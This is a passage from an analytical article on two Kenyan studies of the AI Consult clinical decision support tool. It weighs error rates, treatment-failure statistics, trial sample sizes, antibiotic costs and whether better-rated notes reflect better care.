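The raters also marked specific faults in each visit. In visits with AI Consult, they found fewer wrong main diagnoses, inappropriate medications, missing tests, and cases where the clinician left out patient education or a follow-up plan. No kind of fault was more common with the tool.

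Visits with the same clinician tend to be similar, so a few unusually careful clinicians in one group could distort the comparison. Korom and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounted for this and adjusted for the clinic and the patient's age, sex and insurance. The reductions in diagnosis errors (17%) and treatment errors (12%) hardly changed. The reduction in history-taking errors fell to 25%, and the reduction in investigation errors stayed at about 10% but was no longer statistically significant.

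The paper projects that giving every clinician the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This is too high because the 400,000 includes kinds of visits that the study excluded, such as dental visits and requests for a laboratory test. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the 79-day study, a rate of about 406,000 a year, and a third of them were of the excluded kinds. Leaving those out lowers the projection to about 19,000.

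### What the rollout's patients reported

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Only 38.5% of patients answered, and those who didn't may have fared differently.

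Other outcomes were almost the same in both groups. About 6% of patients made an unplanned return to Penda, and about 3% went to another clinic or hospital on their own.

Even if the half-point difference in recovery were real, it would mean that only about one in 14 of the avoided treatment errors affected whether a patient felt better a week later. That is plausible, because most people with a cold or a mild stomach infection recover whatever the clinician prescribes.

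Patients' behaviour can be a misleading guide to the quality of their care. Among patients prescribed a medication that physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medications were all judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. The two groups may also have had different illnesses. If Korom and colleagues are right, a tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could lead more patients to look for them elsewhere, and an outcome measure that counts return visits could make better prescribing look like worse care.

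### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

Follow-up was far more complete in the randomized trial, in which Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with 90 of about 9,700 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

The raw result therefore slightly favours the control group, but the adjusted result favours AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool, and for an event this rare it is nearly the same as a ratio of percentages. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be

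(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The reversal probably occurred mainly because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. The trial team assigned clinicians at random across the network, and each clinic had only six or seven on average, so the split within a clinic could easily be uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the tool was common, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

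An example with invented numbers shows how this works.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 failures in 1,000 patients (1.5%) | 60 in 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 failures in 4,000 patients (2.6%) | 100 in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it went to the clinic where failures were more common. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, so their comparison is closer to one between patients at the same clinic.

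The adjusted figure of 0.77 is the better estimate, but it is far from the unadjusted 1.08. The difference implies that patients in the AI Consult group started with odds of failure about 40% higher, for reasons unrelated to the tool. Readers can't check this directly because the main text doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic. There were only 196 failures in all, an average of about 12 per clinic.

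Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the network average. Estimates for clinics with very few failures would therefore tend to favour the tool too, whatever happened in those clinics.

### The reported 23% decrease

The trial recorded 102 treatment failures with the tool and 94 without it. In July 2026, NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", though not a statistically significant one. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, which estimates the tool's effect if the two groups had been alike. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial can't show whether the tool has a useful benefit or none.

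Other accounts report only the raw rates, from which a reader could conclude the opposite, that the tool made things slightly worse. The University of Birmingham press release and EconoTimes' October 2026 article *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* both give 2.2% and 2.0% without the adjusted result. The EconoTimes article also calls the trial's tool separate from the one in the rollout, although Agweyu and colleagues describe the two as almost identical.

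About 2% of patients in each group had a treatment failure. After adjustment, the trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

### How large a trial would have to be

The trial team designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval narrowly excludes an effect that large, so AI Consult almost certainly didn't halve treatment failure in these clinics.

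Agweyu and colleagues' estimate was less precise because they had planned for a larger effect than the tool seems to have had. They attribute this to failures being rarer than they had expected, but the failure rate in the control group was 2.0%, and their plan had assumed 2%.

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care" and that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The paper's figure of more than 100,000 patients refers to hospitalizations and deaths, which are even rarer.

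The number of patients needed to study treatment failure depends on how small a benefit the researchers want to detect. In a rough calculation using the trial's planning assumptions, detecting an effect as large as the trial's estimate would take about 44,000 patients. Detecting a reduction of about 13% would take around 140,000, which is close to Mateen's figure.

Penda couldn't run such a trial simply by continuing for longer. Because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, each additional patient adds less information than the one before. Researchers allow for this by dividing the number of patients by the design effect:

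design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how similar one clinician's patients are. The trial team assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which makes *ρ* about 0.0056. With 50 clinicians in each group, the trial could never provide more information than about 8,900 unrelated patients per group (50 ÷ 0.0056), however long it ran. Detecting the estimated effect would take about 13,300 per group. Recruiting the 44,000 patients at 90 per clinician would take almost 500 clinicians, nearly five times as many as took part.

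The 14-day limit is a separate problem because some benefits take longer to appear. If a red alert leads a clinician to treat a toddler's iron deficiency anemia, the child may benefit for years, but even without treatment, the case would probably not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues accept that the follow-up may have been too short.

They also suggest that Penda's care was already good, which left less room for improvement. But in the rollout, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the control group's visits. Either many of those errors do little harm in the short term, or those physicians were too strict.

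### Better-rated notes, similar prescribing

The trial's clearest benefit was higher ratings for clinicians' notes. The panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. With AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. If half of the control group's notes reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 63% of the AI Consult group's notes did.

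The trial team also checked how clinicians handled several common problems where a right answer is easier to define. They found no clear difference for four of these.

| Outcome | Control group | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate antibiotic decision for a patient with a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drug given after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
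| New diagnosis of hypertension in an adult | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in a child under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |

The groups were small for every outcome except hypertension, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect on the others. Still, these figures are disappointing for a tool meant to catch such problems. In both groups, more than three quarters of patients with fever got an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues think the habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for advice to change.

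The malnutrition result is directly relevant to the red alerts because Penda's instructions require one when a clinician leaves out malnutrition that the arm measurement shows. The main text doesn't explain how the team selected the 250 children. If their measurements did show malnutrition, most of them left without the diagnosis even when the clinician had AI Consult, which has a specific rule for it. The model may have failed to apply the rule, or clinicians may have closed the alerts.

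Clinicians with the tool classified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50% compared with 54% in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have led clinicians to classify some patients as already having diabetes instead of being at risk. Their figures give little support for this, because the AI Consult group had 131 fewer patients classified as at risk, but diabetes diagnoses were nearly equal, with 32 in the AI Consult group and 33 in the control group. The difference could also be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

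### Cheaper antibiotics and a four-cent fee

AI Consult reduced antibiotic spending by an adjusted average of 15 US cents per patient (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), out of a total of a little under four dollars. This saving was larger than the model's fee of four cents per patient. Clinicians in both groups were about equally likely to treat a fever with an antibiotic, so those using AI Consult may have chosen cheaper drugs. The fever comparison may also have been too small to detect a modest drop in prescribing.

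The net saving of 11 cents is uncertain. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they compared several categories of medication. One extra minute of a clinician's time would wipe out the saving if that time costs more than about $6.60 an hour. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building the tool and coaching clinicians. If patients and insurers pay for the antibiotics, the 15-cent saving goes to them, and Penda still pays the four-cent cost.

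### Whether patients got better care

Physicians rated the notes higher in both studies, but the tool prompts clinicians for missing details, which could make the notes fuller even if care did not improve.

The rollout's results partly fit the objection that AI Consult improved notes rather than care, because errors fell most for history, which clinicians can improve just by writing more, and much less for diagnosis and treatment. In the trial, ratings for diagnosis and treatment improved about as much as those for completeness. This could mean care improved too, but reviewers may also rate a diagnosis more generously when the note is thorough.

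The sceptics' best evidence is a study in Nigeria by Abaluck and colleagues. After feedback from a language model, health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of their 660 patients and the prescriptions for 54%, and most said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, found them little or no better.

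Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anemia tests that did. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Part of the reason was that the model's advice was about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the on-site physician's decisions as toward them. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. The advice improved when the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

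Abaluck and colleagues cite the rollout study as an example of research that relies on reading records afterward. They argue that this method tests whether a record is internally consistent but can't detect what the clinician missed or chose not to write down. If a clinician never asks a woman with abdominal pain about her periods, a reviewer may find the diagnosis reasonable from the note.

The Nigerian result may not carry over to Penda. The Nigerian health workers train mainly for community outreach and basic care, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They weren't treating the patients, so they had less reason to weigh the advice carefully. Their tool gave feedback once per patient, and Penda's instructions to the model contain more local detail than most. The on-site physicians could also be wrong, and a plan that differs from theirs isn't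 always worse. Still, the study shows that reviewers can prefer AI-assisted notes even when a physician who has met the patient sees no real gain.

Some of the evidence from Penda is harder to attribute to better note-taking, particularly the drop in inappropriate medications and lower spending on antibiotics. AI Consult probably improved some prescriptions and improved the notes much more.

### Views from outside the project

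Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and data scientist who wasn't involved in the trial, told NPR that it was important because it went beyond simulated tests. Chen was most interested in whether AI could help more people get care, for example by drafting notes so that clinicians have time for more patients, but the trial didn't address this.

Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, was more wary. *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warned of "premature celebration", citing the enthusiastic reception of the rollout study and the different results from two Kenyan studies of the same tool. The article appeared in March 2026, about three months before the trial was published in Nature Medicine.

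In both the rollout study and the trial, physicians preferred the records of clinicians who had AI Consult, and researchers found no significant difference in patient outcomes. The studies' headline results look less alike because the rollout study's main result came from the records, while the trial's was treatment failure.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues more broadly that common tests of medical AI supply a complete history and score the answer, although safe care requires working with sparse information, deciding what to ask next, and catching the rare dangerous case. The Penda studies avoid part of this criticism because they used real visits, but the physicians who rated the notes still had to rely on the recorded history.

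The trial's investigators don't claim that it showed a benefit to patients. Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering", yet expects such tools to have an "important incremental effect" and is working to bring AI Consult to other countries. Denniston, also an investigator, points out that many primary care patients would recover without much treatment, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning might change outcomes too little to measure. That is probably true of Penda's patients, but then the case for the tool depends on the quality of care, and the evidence for that comes mostly from notes.

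### How much the colours contributed

Both studies tested AI Consult as a whole, so neither can separate the effect of the colours from that of the advice. If the tool reduced errors, the same advice in a plain text box might have reduced them as much, or clinicians might have ignored the advice without the pop-ups.

Korom and colleagues separately analyzed visits from the rollout in which the model returned at least one red response for the type of error in question, including responses hidden from clinicians in the control group. In these visits, diagnosis errors were 31.5% lower with AI Consult, compared with 16% lower in all visits. Treatment errors were 18% lower in these visits and 13% lower in all visits. The larger reductions in visits with red responses hint that the red pop-ups caused much of the overall reduction in errors.

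The comparison isn't entirely fair, because seeing the alerts changed which visits had a red response. Clinicians who learned to avoid simple mistakes would have had fewer red alerts about them, so their remaining red visits may have been harder. Clinicians who saw the alerts also edited their records more often, which triggered more checks and created more chances of a red response for a minor problem. Even a fair comparison would show only that the tool helped most when the model found a serious problem. To measure what the colours add, Penda would need a third group of clinicians who get the same advice without colours or pop-ups.
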